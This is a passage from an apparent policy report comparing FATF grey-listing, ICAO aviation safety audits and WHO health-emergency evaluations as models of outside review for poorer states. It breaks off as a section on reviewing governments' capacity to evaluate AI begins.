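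In practice the FATF is more patient with both than with Vietnam, a much more capable state. In October 2026 it warned Vietnam that it would consider next steps if it saw no tangible improvements by the next plenary, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, Finanssivalvonta. This leniency is probably wise, since moving Haiti to the black list would make it harder to send money to a country that badly needs it. But it also means that the threat of black-listing puts little pressure on the weakest states.

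Laos and Nepal, two other poor countries, which the FATF listed in February 2025, also fixed laws first. The first specific gap that the FATF credited Laos with closing was in its legal definition of terrorist financing. Between October 2025 and June 2026, Nepal completed only one task, fixing its legal rules for financial sanctions. Laos completed none of its nine outstanding tasks in that period, which included training police and analysing more financial intelligence.

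Yemen has the opposite problem, because it built institutions and then lost much of the state around them. In June 2014, the FATF judged Yemen's plan complete and credited the country with improved bank supervision and customer checks. Houthi forces seized the capital that September, and since 2016 Yemen has had two rival central banks. The FATF's statement on Yemen still describes the 2014 reforms.

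Syria may now be able to leave the grey list. Rebels overthrew its government in December 2024, and the new one is seeking better relations with the FATF. In July 2026 the head of MENAFATF, the regional body for the Middle East and North Africa, led a delegation to Damascus and promised more technical assistance, according to *MENAFATF backs Syria's efforts to strengthen anti-money laundering framework* (Hadawe, 2026), a report for Syria's state news agency. *هيئة مكافحة غسل الأموال تبحث مع وفد (MENAFATF) تعزيز جاهزية سوريا* (Hassan, 2026), for the same agency, put the country's next evaluation in 2027. In October a Syrian delegation attended an FATF plenary after more than 15 years away, according to *Après 15 ans d’absence... la Syrie participe à la réunion du GAFI* (Al Hariri, 2026).

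A state news agency has a strong incentive to present this as progress, but if the regional body can hold meetings in Damascus, an FATF inspection may soon be possible too. It is unclear what inspectors would assess, because the plan dates from 2010 and the government that agreed to it and carried it out no longer exists. The 2027 evaluation will reveal much more about Syria's current laws and staff, and Syria could receive a new set of failing grades before the FATF has closed the old case.

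Inspectors managed to visit Burkina Faso and the DRC during their wars, so insecurity alone does not explain why Syria and Yemen stayed on the list. The difference is probably whether a team can safely reach the ministries and whether one government controls them. Where these conditions aren't met, reviewers could still interview officials abroad or examine case files remotely.

### Sparing the least developed countries

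In June 2024 the FATF agreed to change how it chooses countries for the review that can lead to listing. FATF (2024) described the new criteria as more "cognisant of the capacity challenges" of the least developed countries, a category of very poor and vulnerable states defined by the UN. It published the terms that October. A state with failing grades is now a priority for "active review" if it meets one of three conditions:

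- it is a member of the FATF;
- it is on the World Bank's list of high-income countries and has more than two banks;
- its financial sector has assets above $10 billion, measured by the amount of money in circulation and in bank deposits.

The last threshold used to be $5 billion. A least developed country is not a priority even if it exceeds the new one, "unless the FATF agrees" that it poses a significant risk of money laundering, terrorist financing or the financing of weapons of mass destruction. If the FATF reviews such a country, it can allow two years for reforms, instead of one, before deciding whether to list it.

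States that fail their evaluation but aren't a priority still have to report on their progress. Under the FATF's procedures for its own evaluations, these states typically report after about three years, while a state under active review reports after one. If the regional bodies follow the same timetable, a poor country that fails but isn't a priority will go much longer before it has to report.

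The FATF has conceded part of the case against listing weak states. It said that it changed its listing process to "relieve pressures on least developed countries" and to contribute to more adequate support for countries with low capacity. This suggests that it did not think the pressure was doing these countries much good. The current procedures (FATF 2022, as amended in June 2026) still include support for low-capacity countries as one purpose of the revised process.

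In the same announcement, the FATF said that the process benefits listed countries by letting them build stronger systems, and it has not said that listing fails in such countries. Its other reason for the change is that small financial sectors pose little danger to the rest of the world. The exception follows this reasoning, since a risky country loses its protection however little capacity it has. The FATF also said that illicit money does the most damage in the least developed countries. Its new rules therefore shift attention from the countries that suffer most from financial crime to those that endanger the international financial system.

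Burkina Faso, Mozambique and the DRC are all least developed countries, so the FATF would not normally have reviewed them under the new criteria. They are the three cases that best support listing as a way to build capacity in poor states, but the FATF now intends to avoid cases like them. It might have reviewed them anyway, because terrorist groups operate in all three. That exception is most likely to apply to states at war, which are also among the least able to carry out a plan.

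The change applies only to evaluations in the new round. The FATF put Angola on the list in October 2024, the month it published the new terms, and added Laos and Nepal four months later. All three were least developed countries at the time. Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen also remain under the old rules.

The new policy could show how much the pressure contributed. Over the next few years, some least developed countries will receive failing grades and avoid review. If they get as much technical assistance as Burkina Faso did but hire fewer analysts, pressure probably mattered. If they hire just as many, help was probably enough. The comparison will work only if donors stay interested in countries that are no longer at risk of listing. They may well lose interest, because a finance minister who has to get off a public list can make a stronger case for a trainer's time than one with a report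 due in three years.

### Who writes the standards

Burkina Faso, Mozambique and the DRC were not members of the FATF, which set their tasks. Most FATF members are rich, none is a low-income country, and South Africa is the only African member. The regional bodies may attend the plenary and join its working groups, but unlike members they can't block a decision. U4 cautions that there is little research on how poorer countries see this arrangement, partly because many of the FATF's meetings are closed.

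The imbalance affects how poor states use their few specialists. All three countries had to work on sanctions, aimed mainly at North Korea and Iran, against the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The risk is real, because people who evade sanctions look for places with weak checks. But a government that is losing territory to insurgents probably wouldn't choose this as one of a newly trained analyst's first jobs.

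In its 2008 guide, the FATF acknowledged that its standards "presume a level of formality in the economy", and that checking customers' identities is difficult where people lack documents. It promised to consider each country's vulnerabilities, but gave few details of how. It also requires every evaluation to interpret the Recommendations in the same way, partly "to protect the FATF brand". This consistency makes the grades comparable and gives a poor country some protection against arbitrary treatment, but it also means that reviewers judge largely cash-based economies by rules designed for countries where most people use banks.

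Poorer states have more influence inside their regional bodies. When Namibia raised the problem of poaching with ESAAMLG, the body's staff began a study of who was involved in wildlife crime in the region, how they were paid and how they laundered the money. The study dealt with a crime that mattered to the members, but it did not change the global standards.

Mexico called for regional bodies to participate more when it held the FATF's presidency in 2010–11. The guest scheme is a recent and modest step in that direction, and Senegal took part in it at the October 2024 plenary, which also removed the country from the list. In 2021 a UN-backed panel on illicit finance proposed a more ambitious change, which would give the plenary universal membership and have groups of countries share representatives. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, suggested an independent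 office to investigate complaints, since states cannot formally appeal the plenary's decisions.

Opponents of equal votes argue that equal voting could lower the standards, because governments with weak controls would want easier tests. That danger is real, but rich members have also protected themselves, as when they blocked a rule that would have brought the United States and Canada under scrutiny. Poorer states could have more say over the order of reforms without power to lower the final standard. A government with ten trained investigators could then assign them first to the crimes that do the most harm in its country.

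## Aviation safety audits backed by flight restrictions

Mozambique was on another international list before it was grey-listed. From 2011 to 2017, the European Union (EU) banned every Mozambican airline from its airspace. According to the news site Club of Mozambique, the EU did so because of concerns about the country's aviation regulator, not the airlines' own safety. The regulator had done badly in an audit by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets technical standards for international flights.

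Like the FATF, ICAO reviews governments rather than companies. But a bad audit result can lead to an official penalty, which the grey list lacks, and crashes are much easier to count than laundered money. If outside pressure can build capacity in poorer states and reduce harm, the evidence should be clearer in aviation than in finance.

### What ICAO's auditors check

ICAO started its current audit programme in 1999, after accidents had risen in the late 1980s and the 1990s. By the end of 2024 it had audited 187 of its 193 member states, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. The audits cover eight areas:

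- aviation law and regulations;
- the organisation of the civil aviation authority;
- licensing and training of pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics;
- aircraft operations;
- airworthiness of aircraft;
- accident and incident investigation;
- air navigation services, such as air traffic control;
- airports.

Auditors work through a standard list of "protocol questions", which had 790 questions in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. They mark each answer satisfactory or not satisfactory, and a state that can't produce enough evidence fails the question. The state's score, called "effective implementation", is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. Questions on aircraft design, for example, don't apply to a country that builds no aircraft.

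This score mixes laws, capacity and results, so despite its name it differs from the FATF's effectiveness grade. ICAO also sorts the questions into eight "critical elements", which separate laws, capacity and results fairly well. Two cover laws and regulations, and three cover the authority's capacity, meaning its structure and funding, its qualified staff, and its tools and technical guidance. The last three cover what the authority does, namely licensing, inspecting and getting safety problems fixed. Unlike the FATF, ICAO therefore grades capacity directly.

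ICAO flags urgent problems separately from a state's audit score. It issues a "significant safety concern" when a state lets an airline or other operator keep working without meeting minimum international standards, which puts flights at immediate risk. A state can clear the flag by fixing that problem, even if it still fails hundreds of other audit questions.

After an audit, the state draws up a plan of corrections, and ICAO verifies them on another visit, or remotely for laws and written procedures. All member states can see the findings, but the public has sometimes seen less. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported that every member had agreed to publish its results, but each could choose between a one-page chart and the full report.

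The programme is short of people and money. It had 114 auditors on its roster at the end of 2024. ICAO's *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process* found that it relied heavily on consultants and on staff lent by others, and that its funding was not guaranteed. In 2025 it completed 20 activities and seven were postponed, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). At that pace many states will wait a decade for a full audit, as they did under the FATF's last round. ICAO is now considering time limits on old results.

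### How other governments add the penalty

Governments, not ICAO, close routes between their own countries and those that do badly in safety audits. They use their own assessments as well as ICAO's.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts foreign regulators in one of two categories. Category 1 means a regulator meets ICAO's standards. Airlines from a Category 2 country can't start or expand services to the United States, either with their own planes or by selling seats on a partner's flights.

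The EU's Air Safety List goes further by banning the airlines on it from flying to, from or over the EU. The EU created the list after Europeans died in several crashes of foreign airlines in the early 2000s (Pierobon, 2016). Investigators had found that inadequate oversight by airlines and authorities was a common factor. The EU can ban one airline, or all of a country's airlines if the regulator can't do its job. The EU draws on ICAO's audits and on inspections of foreign planes at European airports, and it gives the regulator and the airlines a hearing. Travel Tomorrow reported that by June 2026 the list had 154 airlines, 126 of them from 16 countries with inadequate oversight.

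These restrictions differ from the grey list in three ways. They are official, so an airline knows exactly which flights it may not operate, whereas a listed country has to wait to see how foreign banks react. They apply only to aviation, so they do not directly make it harder for a farmer to get a loan or a migrant to send money home. And the governments that impose them are protecting their own passengers and the people under the flight path, which gives them a reason to keep checking that the restrictions are still justified.

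The penalty can still be unfair. A safe airline can lose its routes because its regulator is weak. The EU also has some discretion over when to ban all of a country's airlines. In May 2017 it judged the Nigerian regulator's ability to find and monitor safety problems inadequate, but banned only one Nigerian airline.

The EU list also puts market pressure on airlines. It includes some that don't fly to Europe, to warn travellers elsewhere. Europe Sun's *European Commission updates EU Air Safety* reports an EU survey in which 8% of Europeans said they would still book a flight on a listed airline. But only 12% check the list before they fly, so most would probably not know that their airline was on it.

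### Thailand's ten years

Thailand scored 33.53% in its January 2015 audit, and ICAO flagged how the country certified airlines. The FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 the same year. *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (Shepardson, 2025) attributes the downgrade to a shortage of technical officers and problems with certifying the transport of hazardous goods.

A new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), then began recertifying the country's international airlines in a five-stage process. The first airline passed in February 2017, and CAAT expected to recertify 12 more by the end of June. CAAT also obtained steady funding, improved its inspectors' training and took action against some applicant airlines. The EU followed this closely but never imposed a ban, because its safety information on Thai airlines did not support one, according to the European Commission's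 *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/830* (2017).

The scores in the table come from Asian Aviation's *CAAT* (2025), except the last, which comes from a paper Thailand (2026) presented to other countries' regulators.

| Date | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Full audit, followed by the flag | 33.53% |
| September 2017 | ICAO removed the flag | 41.11% |
| May 2019 | ICAO verified most of the other corrections | 65.83% |
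| September 2021 | Remote check of accident investigation | 66.08% |
| January 2022 | ICAO recalculated the score with new questions | 61.60% |
| August to September 2025 | Full audit | 88.03% |

When ICAO removed the flag, Thailand was still failing nearly six in ten audit questions. The United States took more than seven years longer to restore the top rating. The FAA began its reassessment in November 2024 and found 36 problems, all of which Thailand had resolved by 12 March 2025 (CAAT, *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade*, 2025). The FAA restored the rating in April. Thailand fixed the problems in about four months, which suggests that its regulator had become competent well before it got the rating back.

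Thailand thanked regulators in Singapore, France, the EU and the United States, as well as ICAO's regional office, for helping it prepare for the 2025 audit. Thai staff also made a folder of evidence for each protocol question, with the relevant passages highlighted, and practised in mock interviews. During the audit, staff in a command centre found documents for the auditors.

Some of the rise from 61.60% to 88.03% may therefore reflect better presentation. ICAO has noticed a similar habit among regulators of air traffic services, who often write guidance that mirrors the protocol questions instead of telling inspectors what to verify. But Thailand had also recertified its airlines, and the FAA had independently approved its oversight a few months before the audit. Two reviewers therefore reached a favourable conclusion in the same year, whereas a state that leaves the grey list gets only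 the FATF's opinion.

It is less clear how much the American restriction contributed. ch-aviation (2025) reported that no airline was flying between Thailand and the United States when the FAA restored the rating. CAAT (2025) presented United Airlines' return to Bangkok that October as a sign of renewed confidence, but United had left more than 11 years earlier, before the downgrade, and Category 2 restricted Thai airlines rather than American ones. The downgrade may have hurt Thai airlines more in other countries. The Thai government's *Thailand's Aviation Authority Achieves Major Milestones in 2025* says that the upgrade lets them expand in South Korea, Japan and Hong Kong. Thailand was also trying to clear ICAO's flag and avoid a possible European ban, so its reforms can't be credited to any one of these pressures.

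### Mozambique and Benin leave the EU list

Mozambique spent six years on the EU list, twice as long as it later spent on the grey list. The ICAO audit that led to the ban took place in January 2010, according to Tourism Update's *EU lifts Mozambique aviation ban*. European experts visited in April 2015 and February 2017, and the EU lifted the ban in May 2017.

Between the two visits, Mozambique introduced a new aviation law and a new statute for its regulator, which now had administrative and financial autonomy. The regulator had better offices and more fully qualified inspectors, and the European Commission judged its staffing plan sufficient for the amount of flying in the country.

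The European team also checked the regulator's work by visiting three airlines, including the two largest. The team found that the airlines had their maintenance under control and flew according to the rules. The regulator then turned the team's observations into formal findings against the airlines and made them correct the problems. This is fairly good evidence that the new inspectors could do their jobs. But the Commission did not publish any audit scores or say how many inspectors there were or who had trained them. It mentioned only that the EU's aviation safety agency ran technical assistance projects in countries affected by the list.

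Benin, another least developed country, left the list on the same day. It had more fully qualified inspectors than its own air traffic required, so it set up exchange programmes with its neighbours. Sharing inspectors spreads a fixed cost that is hard for a small state to bear alone.

Checks continued after Mozambique and Benin left the list. The EU told its members to give priority to inspecting planes from both countries that landed at their airports. The FATF has no similar way to examine what a country's supervisors let through. Leaving the list probably brought Mozambique little immediate commercial benefit, because its national airline told the Commission it was concentrating on domestic and regional routes.

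Other countries have found it much harder to leave the list. In 2017, after Mozambique and Benin came off, 16 countries still had all their airlines banned. In June 2026 the number was again 16, though not all the same countries. The EU had just removed Kyrgyzstan, citing its progress over 20 years. In Libya, as in South Sudan, pressure alone had achieved little. The ban there stayed in place in 2017, when the regulator was trying to train staff in what the Commission called a "challenging operational environment".

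### Laws, staff and investigators by region

The average score across the 159 states that ICAO compared rose from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% in 2024, well short of ICAO's goals. ICAO's *Strengthen States' safety oversight capabilities* set a target for every state of 75% by 2022 and 85% by 2026. The table gives average scores in 2024, as percentages, with the 2014 figure for accident investigation in the last column.

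| Region | Main aviation law | Qualified staff | Getting problems fixed | Accident investigation | Accident investigation, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 85 | 67 | 70 | 64 | 62 |
| Middle East | 84 | 63 | 61 | 69 | 63 |
| South America | 78 | 66 | 64 | 62 | 67 |
| North and Central America and Caribbean | 75 | 64 | 57 | 55 | 64 |
| Asia and Pacific | 69 | 57 | 57 | 51 | 46 |
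| Western and Central Africa | 83 | 61 | 36 | 50 | 40 |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 74 | 60 | 38 | 44 | 31 |
| World | 78 | 63 | 57 | 56 | 54 |

Western and central Africa has nearly caught up with Europe on aviation law, but scores only about half as high on fixing safety problems. In finance, the FATF found a similar gap between laws and results.

The figures for staff are more encouraging. Among the eight critical elements, qualified staff had the largest score increase worldwide, and in both African regions the score rose from below 35% to about 60%. This is some of the best evidence that repeated reviews and outside help can build capacity in poorer states. But the score mainly reflects whether a state sets qualification requirements and provides training, not how many inspectors it has. ICAO also found that 45% of states don't ensure their authorities can recruit and keep enough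 qualified people, partly because the industry pays more. Meanwhile, the world score for fixing problems rose by only two points in ten years.

The averages also make progress look steadier than it is. When ICAO compared successive audits, the score had risen in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fallen in 39, by an average of 15, although ICAO says that states tend to improve with every new audit. Some of the falls may be due to changes in the questions, which lowered Thailand's score by 4.5 points in 2022, but states can evidently lose capacity too.

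Accident investigation had the lowest score of the eight areas in every region except the Middle East. Only 44% of states have an independent investigation authority, and fewer than a quarter have a comprehensive training programme for investigators. Half have procedures to ensure that accidents are investigated, but only 38% have an effective process for serious incidents, such as near-collisions. Many states therefore miss the chance to learn from a failure before it causes a fatal accident.

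A small state may go years without a crash, so a permanent team of investigators is hard to justify. ICAO lets states delegate investigations to a regional body or another country, provided they keep perhaps one to three people to start the process. ICAO is also short of experts in accident investigation, with only 14 auditors who can assess it. According to Asian Aviation, Thailand's 2019 check left out accident investigation because of this shortage.

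### Whether better oversight prevents accidents

ICAO bases its case that the audits have made flying safer on a projection. It took the lowest annual fatal accident rate from 1975 to 1999 and calculated how many fatal accidents there would have been since then if that rate had applied to the number of flights that took place. The actual number of fatal accidents was far lower.

This shows that flying became much safer, but not that the audits were responsible. The projection assumes that safety would have stopped improving in 1999 without the audits, although aircraft and cockpit technology kept getting better. ICAO acknowledges that technology and other safety measures contributed. A stronger test would compare accident rates over many years between states whose audit scores rose and similar states whose scores did not.

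Regional figures do fit the idea that oversight matters. Africa had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025, the highest rate of any region, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. The global rate was 1.32, and sub-Saharan states averaged about 60% in audits, BusinessDay reported. But poor countries tend to have weak regulators, poorly equipped airports and older planes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of oversight.

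The African rate is also based on just seven accidents. One more would have raised it by about 1.1 per million, nearly as much as the global rate. Deaths vary even more. Flight Safety Foundation reported that the worldwide fatal accident rate fell by more than half in 2025, yet deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single Air India crash killed 260 people. A country with a few thousand flights a year could go a decade without a crash even if its regulator were terrible.

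Weak accident investigation makes the evidence worse. IATA puts accidents it can't classify, often for lack of information, in a separate category, and African airlines account for most of those since 2018. It is hardest to find out what went wrong in the countries where oversight most needs improvement.

### Why the penalty suits aviation

Aviation's technical standards are stable. They rest on a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, and many concern physical things that change slowly, such as the safety area at the end of a runway. An inspector trained this year will still know most of what the job requires in five years. The same may not be true of inspectors under a proposal, borrowed partly from this regime, to certify states' oversight of AI.

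Serious accidents are also hard to hide, and they can expose weaknesses that reviewers have missed. The European Commission had found no major safety problems with Bolivian airlines before a plane operated by one of them, LaMia, crashed in November 2016. Within four months, the crash had led the Commission to question Bolivia's regulator about its oversight, though the Commission decided against a ban. A bank may launder money for years without any similar event to alert foreign supervisors.

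Finally, almost everyone involved wants flights to be safe. A crash can ruin an airline, while a bank can profit from a criminal's deposits as long as nobody notices. Rich countries also have a direct reason to train foreign inspectors, because their own citizens fly on the planes. This shared interest is weaker where few foreigners fly. By the end of 2024, ICAO had never audited six states: three small island countries (Dominica, Kiribati and Tuvalu) and three countries that have been through civil war (Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen).

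## Health emergency reviews without a penalty

South Sudan and Yemen, which ICAO has never audited, have both had outside reviews of how well they could handle an epidemic. The World Health Organization (WHO) organises these Joint External Evaluations (JEEs) for governments that ask for one. Because Yemen is divided, WHO evaluated the two sides separately. Its online register, *Joint External Evaluation*, lists missions for Aden in May 2023 and Sanaa that August.

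A country that scores badly is not put on a list, and no bank or government has to treat it differently. The evaluations therefore give some idea of what review and assistance can achieve without the threat of a penalty, which accompanies them in finance and aviation.

### A review by invitation

The International Health Regulations are legally binding and require states to be able to detect dangerous outbreaks and keep them from spreading abroad. Each state must also grade itself every year, and almost all do. *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (AMSA International, 2026) counts 195 of these self-assessments. But after the 2014 to 2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, a review committee advised against relying on self-assessment alone. WHO responded by introducing the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) in February 2016 (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, *Estimating global public health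 security preparedness capacity*, 2026).

After a government requests an evaluation, experts from its own ministries score the country. Foreign specialists then spend about a week going through the evidence with them. In Vanuatu in June 2025, the visiting team had 11 experts from nine countries, according to WHO's *Joint external evaluation of the International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities*. The two groups settle the scores by consensus, which gives the government more influence over its grades than it has under the FATF, where it can only dispute a draft.

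The current edition of the test, from 2022, has 56 indicators in 19 technical areas, such as vaccination, laboratories, disease surveillance, food safety and border health. Each indicator gets a score from 1 to 5:

- 1: no capacity;
- 2: limited capacity;
- 3: developed capacity;
- 4: demonstrated capacity;
- 5: sustainable capacity.

WHO publishes the report with a list of priority actions, and the government is supposed to turn these into a costed national action plan. WHO recommends a new evaluation every four or five years.

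Papua New Guinea had its first Joint External Evaluation in August 2026, six months after the FATF put it on the grey list. It was the 196th mission, and 130 states had taken part by then, according to WHO's *Many hands, one goal* (2026). Participation varies widely by region. All 47 states in WHO's African region had been evaluated by April 2022, according to *Implementing Joint External Evaluations of the International Health Regulations (2005) capacities*. Bishowkarma and colleagues could use only two evaluations from the Americas, where some states prefer a voluntary review based on their annual self-assessment. Reviews without a penalty have therefore at least reached the region with the most low-income states.

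### How scores changed

There have been 196 missions in 130 states, or 66 more missions than states. A few were split missions like Yemen's, so roughly 60 states have had a second evaluation.

The results vary a lot between countries. Nigeria's score rose from 39% in 2017 to 54% in 2023, allAfrica reported. *National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness* (Osborne, Vandi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uganda's average barely moved, from 2.70 out of 5 in 2017 to 2.75 in 2023, and that the DRC's fell from 1.85 in 2018 to 1.63 in 2023.

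The JEE became stricter between the two evaluations. Sierra Leone, which grades itself on the JEE questions every year, rose from 44% in 2018 to 57% in 2020. It then dropped to 51% in 2021, when it switched to a stricter edition, according to *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan*. Uganda may therefore have improved somewhat despite its flat score, and the DRC's fall may partly reflect the harder test. The change also makes Nigeria's rise more impressive.

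*Nigeria's public health response to disease outbreaks* found that Nigeria, a lower-middle-income country, improved in surveillance, health workforce training and checks at points of entry, but that funding and work below the national level stayed weak. In Sierra Leone, which is poorer, the clearest change was in the share of human-health indicators rated at the lowest level, "no capacity", which fell from 33% in 2018 to 14% in 2020.

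Uganda also graded itself between its two outside evaluations. *Building National Health Security Through a Rapid Self-Assessment and Annual Operational Plan* reports a rise from 50% in 2017 to 60% in 2021, with 17 of 49 indicators up, 31 unchanged and one down. Two years later, the outside team found almost no overall gain. The change of edition and generous self-grading could each explain some of this difference.

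Laws are among the weakest areas in health, whereas in finance and aviation they are usually ahead of practice. Across the evaluated countries, the average score in May 2025 was 42% for legal instruments, compared with 69% for immunisation and 64% for surveillance, according to the dashboard on WHO's *Joint External Evaluation* page. The DRC had managed three Ebola outbreaks shortly before its 2023 evaluation, yet the reviewers found no law that regulated quarantine or established its emergency operations centre. Perhaps parliaments pass laws when a foreign body sets a deadline, and no government risks a penalty for an outdated public health act. Clinics may improve when somebody pays for them, and donors have paid for vaccination in poor countries for decades.

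### Money for the action plans

The evaluations have produced far more recommendations than governments have carried out. *Protecting the world from infectious disease threats* (Resolve to Save Lives, 2023) reports that evaluations of 100 countries identified over 7,000 priority actions, few of which had been addressed. *New report warns of the consequences of inaction on preparedness* (Devex) reports that 59 countries had action plans in 2019, but none had full financing.

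Uganda began its plan with only partial funding. *Contribution of the one health approach to strengthening health security in Uganda* tracked 96 activities in five technical areas over the plan's first 14 months, to October 2020. About 37% were fully funded, 41% were partly funded and 23% had no funding. By the end of that period, Uganda had completed fewer than one in ten of the activities, although most of the rest were under way and the pandemic had taken up much of the time.

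Nobody can calculate the worldwide funding shortfall, because few countries publish what their plans would cost. *An incomplete picture* (Weets, Eaneff and Katz, 2024) found that only nine of the 82 countries with plans had published itemised costs. The best regional estimate comes from 30 African plans summarised in *Spatial and temporal distribution of infectious disease epidemics*. Their costs ranged from about $7 million in Eswatini to $700 million in the DRC, and implied that the whole region needed $2.5 billion to $3 billion a year. That is only $2.50 to $3 per person, but governments and donors had not raised it. In April 2026, WHO's *National Action Plan for Health Security* dashboard also listed dozens of plans as outdated and only a handful as current, with no dates for most of the others.

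The Pandemic Fund, which gives grants to low- and middle-income countries, is the main attempt to link the evaluations to money. Countries initially expressed interest in $5.5 billion of funding, but the first round had $300 million in total, less than half the estimated cost of the DRC's plan alone.

The Pandemic Fund's *Scoring and Weighting Methodology* (2026), which sets the rules for the fourth round, doesn't award or deduct points for a country's JEE scores themselves. A country gets points for clearly summarising what assessments from the last four years found, and for proposing a project that fits its national plans. An application must score at least 80% overall and in each of five sections. Poorer states get easier terms on their own contribution. A low-income state earns top marks for contributing more than 70 cents per dollar of grant, while a lower-middle-income state needs to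 contribute about $4. A state in or near debt distress doesn't have to contribute cash. But the rules also reward a diagram of the project's logic and an account of how stakeholders helped design the project, which favours governments with good grant writers.

WHO says that assessments it supported helped 12 countries in the western Pacific get $68.5 million from the fund in 2025. One of them, Papua New Guinea, did not have its first JEE until 2026, so other kinds of assessment can evidently help countries get this money too.

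The fund's 2023 framework for judging its grants counted maintaining or raising a JEE score as a grant result. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, objected that the JEE is a diagnostic tool. Some indicators record whether a written procedure exists, which is weak evidence of how well anyone follows it. CGD compared the JEE to a driving test, which people can pass without being good drivers. Using the scores this way also gives governments, which help set them, mixed incentives. A low score before a grant helps to show need, and a higher one afterwards shows success.

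### COVID-19 and the scores

The pandemic was the first global test of whether countries with high scores did better in an emergency, and on the whole they did not. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* that JEE scores were not correlated with how quickly countries detected COVID-19 or how many people died of it. The same was true of the Global Health Security Index, which outside researchers compile without asking the countries' permission.

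A simple correlation could mislead, because COVID-19 killed mostly older people and rich countries have both older populations and better scores. Later studies tried to allow for such differences. Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, adjusted for factors including age, wealth, health spending and access to care. Bishowkarma and colleagues cite this study and an analysis of 177 countries among those that found no clear link between preparedness scores and COVID-19 outcomes. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* used regressions on 96 countries evaluated from 2016 to 2019 and also found that the scores predicted COVID-19 outcomes poorly, although higher scores went with lower death rates from other infectious diseases.

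Defenders of the JEE reply that it measures capacity, not political choices. A country can have excellent laboratories and a president who ignores their findings. Bishowkarma and colleagues, who work for WHO, add that many other factors affect recorded outcomes, including how well a country reports its data. Ledesma and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, found that better-prepared countries had more complete records of infections and deaths. More complete records can make a country's outcomes look worse than those of a country that misses many deaths.

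These are good reasons not to dismiss the scores. The result for other diseases also suggests that they measure something real, although richer countries would probably have fewer infectious deaths anyway. But if political choices can outweigh capacity in the worst emergencies, a government that raises its score from 2 to 3 can't assume that fewer people will die in the next pandemic.

WHO has since revised the test, and it also encourages exercises in which officials respond to an imaginary outbreak. It is due to launch a worldwide programme of these exercises on 7 December 2026. A health system that has plans and capacities is not always ready to act, according to WHO's *Global Launch of HorizonX* (2026). An exercise can reveal that nobody answers the emergency number at night, which a review of documents would probably miss.

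### Ebola in Uganda and the DRC

A more recent outbreak fits the scores much better. On 15 May 2026 the DRC declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola, and Uganda confirmed its first case the same day. There was no licensed vaccine or treatment for it, so better access to medicines can't explain what followed. The table uses figures from Osborne and colleagues. The scores are averages out of 5 from October 2023, when reviewers used the same edition of the test in both countries.

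| | Uganda | DRC |
|---|---|---|
| All 56 indicators | 2.75 | 1.63 |
| Health emergency management | 3.50 | 1.17 |
| Points of entry | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| Confirmed cases in 2026 | 20 (outbreak over on 27 August) | 7,890 (by 23 September) |

Osborne and colleagues warn that their review can't show that preparedness caused the difference. The DRC had suspected cases going back to March, in a region with armed conflict and more than two million displaced people. Uganda mostly had to detect infected travellers, who accounted for 14 of its first 19 cases.

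Still, the evaluation had identified weaknesses that mattered. The DRC's national emergency plan listed 188 rapid response teams as required and none as available. Within two weeks of declaring the outbreak, the government wrote a response plan far more specific than its standing ones, so it had people who could draft a good plan. But it had not prepared trained teams and supplies before the outbreak, even after two published evaluations. *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness* found that governments across east Africa had often failed to fund their commitments from their own budgets.

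### Candour without a penalty

A government has less reason to hide its weaknesses when admitting them carries no penalty and may attract funding. The DRC agreed to a published report that gave it the lowest score on 29 of 56 indicators. States threatened with a penalty tend to prepare a defence, as Thailand did with its folders of evidence and mock interviews.

But governments can overrate themselves even when they face no penalty. Bishowkarma and colleagues matched 108 JEEs with the scores the same states had given themselves that year. The self-assessments were 13 points higher on average, on a 100-point scale. The gap shrank from 20 points in 2016–17 to 6 in 2022–23. Clearer definitions probably helped, and some of the early gap arose because the first self-assessment form didn't use the five-point scale. The two sets of scores agreed more closely for countries with low capacity than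 for those with middling capacity. Bishowkarma and colleagues suggest that officials may count a capacity as sufficient because it exists, whereas outsiders ask whether it works. Pride and habit could produce the same error without any threat of grey-listing.

The DRC's anti-money-laundering and health records are a poor measure of what pressure adds. The country completed all 23 measures in its action plan during four years on the grey list, while its average health score fell in the five years between evaluations. But the FATF judged only whether that plan was complete, whereas the health reviewers graded everything again on a harder test. The tasks also differ, because a financial intelligence unit is one office in the capital, while outbreak control needs staff and supplies across an enormous country. Nigeria's health score rose by 15 points without any penalty, so pressure isn't always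 necessary.

The JEE's overall record also cannot isolate the effect of pressure. States volunteer for it, and those that do may already want to improve. The pandemic came between most countries' first and second evaluations, bringing new money and a very strong reason to spend it on health. Voluntary review is also easier to promote in health, because governments have their own reasons to want early warning of Ebola. A government whose officials or their friends profit from lax banks may ignore an invitation to have those banks inspected.

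## How well states can evaluate AI, and how a review would test it

No international body sends inspectors to check whether a government can evaluate AI, that is, test an AI model or system for dangerous abilities, failures and weak safeguards. The closest thing is a desk study, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assesses how ready 24 countries are to deal with the risks of the most capable AI systems. No country faces a penalty for a poor result, so the study is more like the health reviews than the grey list.

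### A desk study of 24 countries

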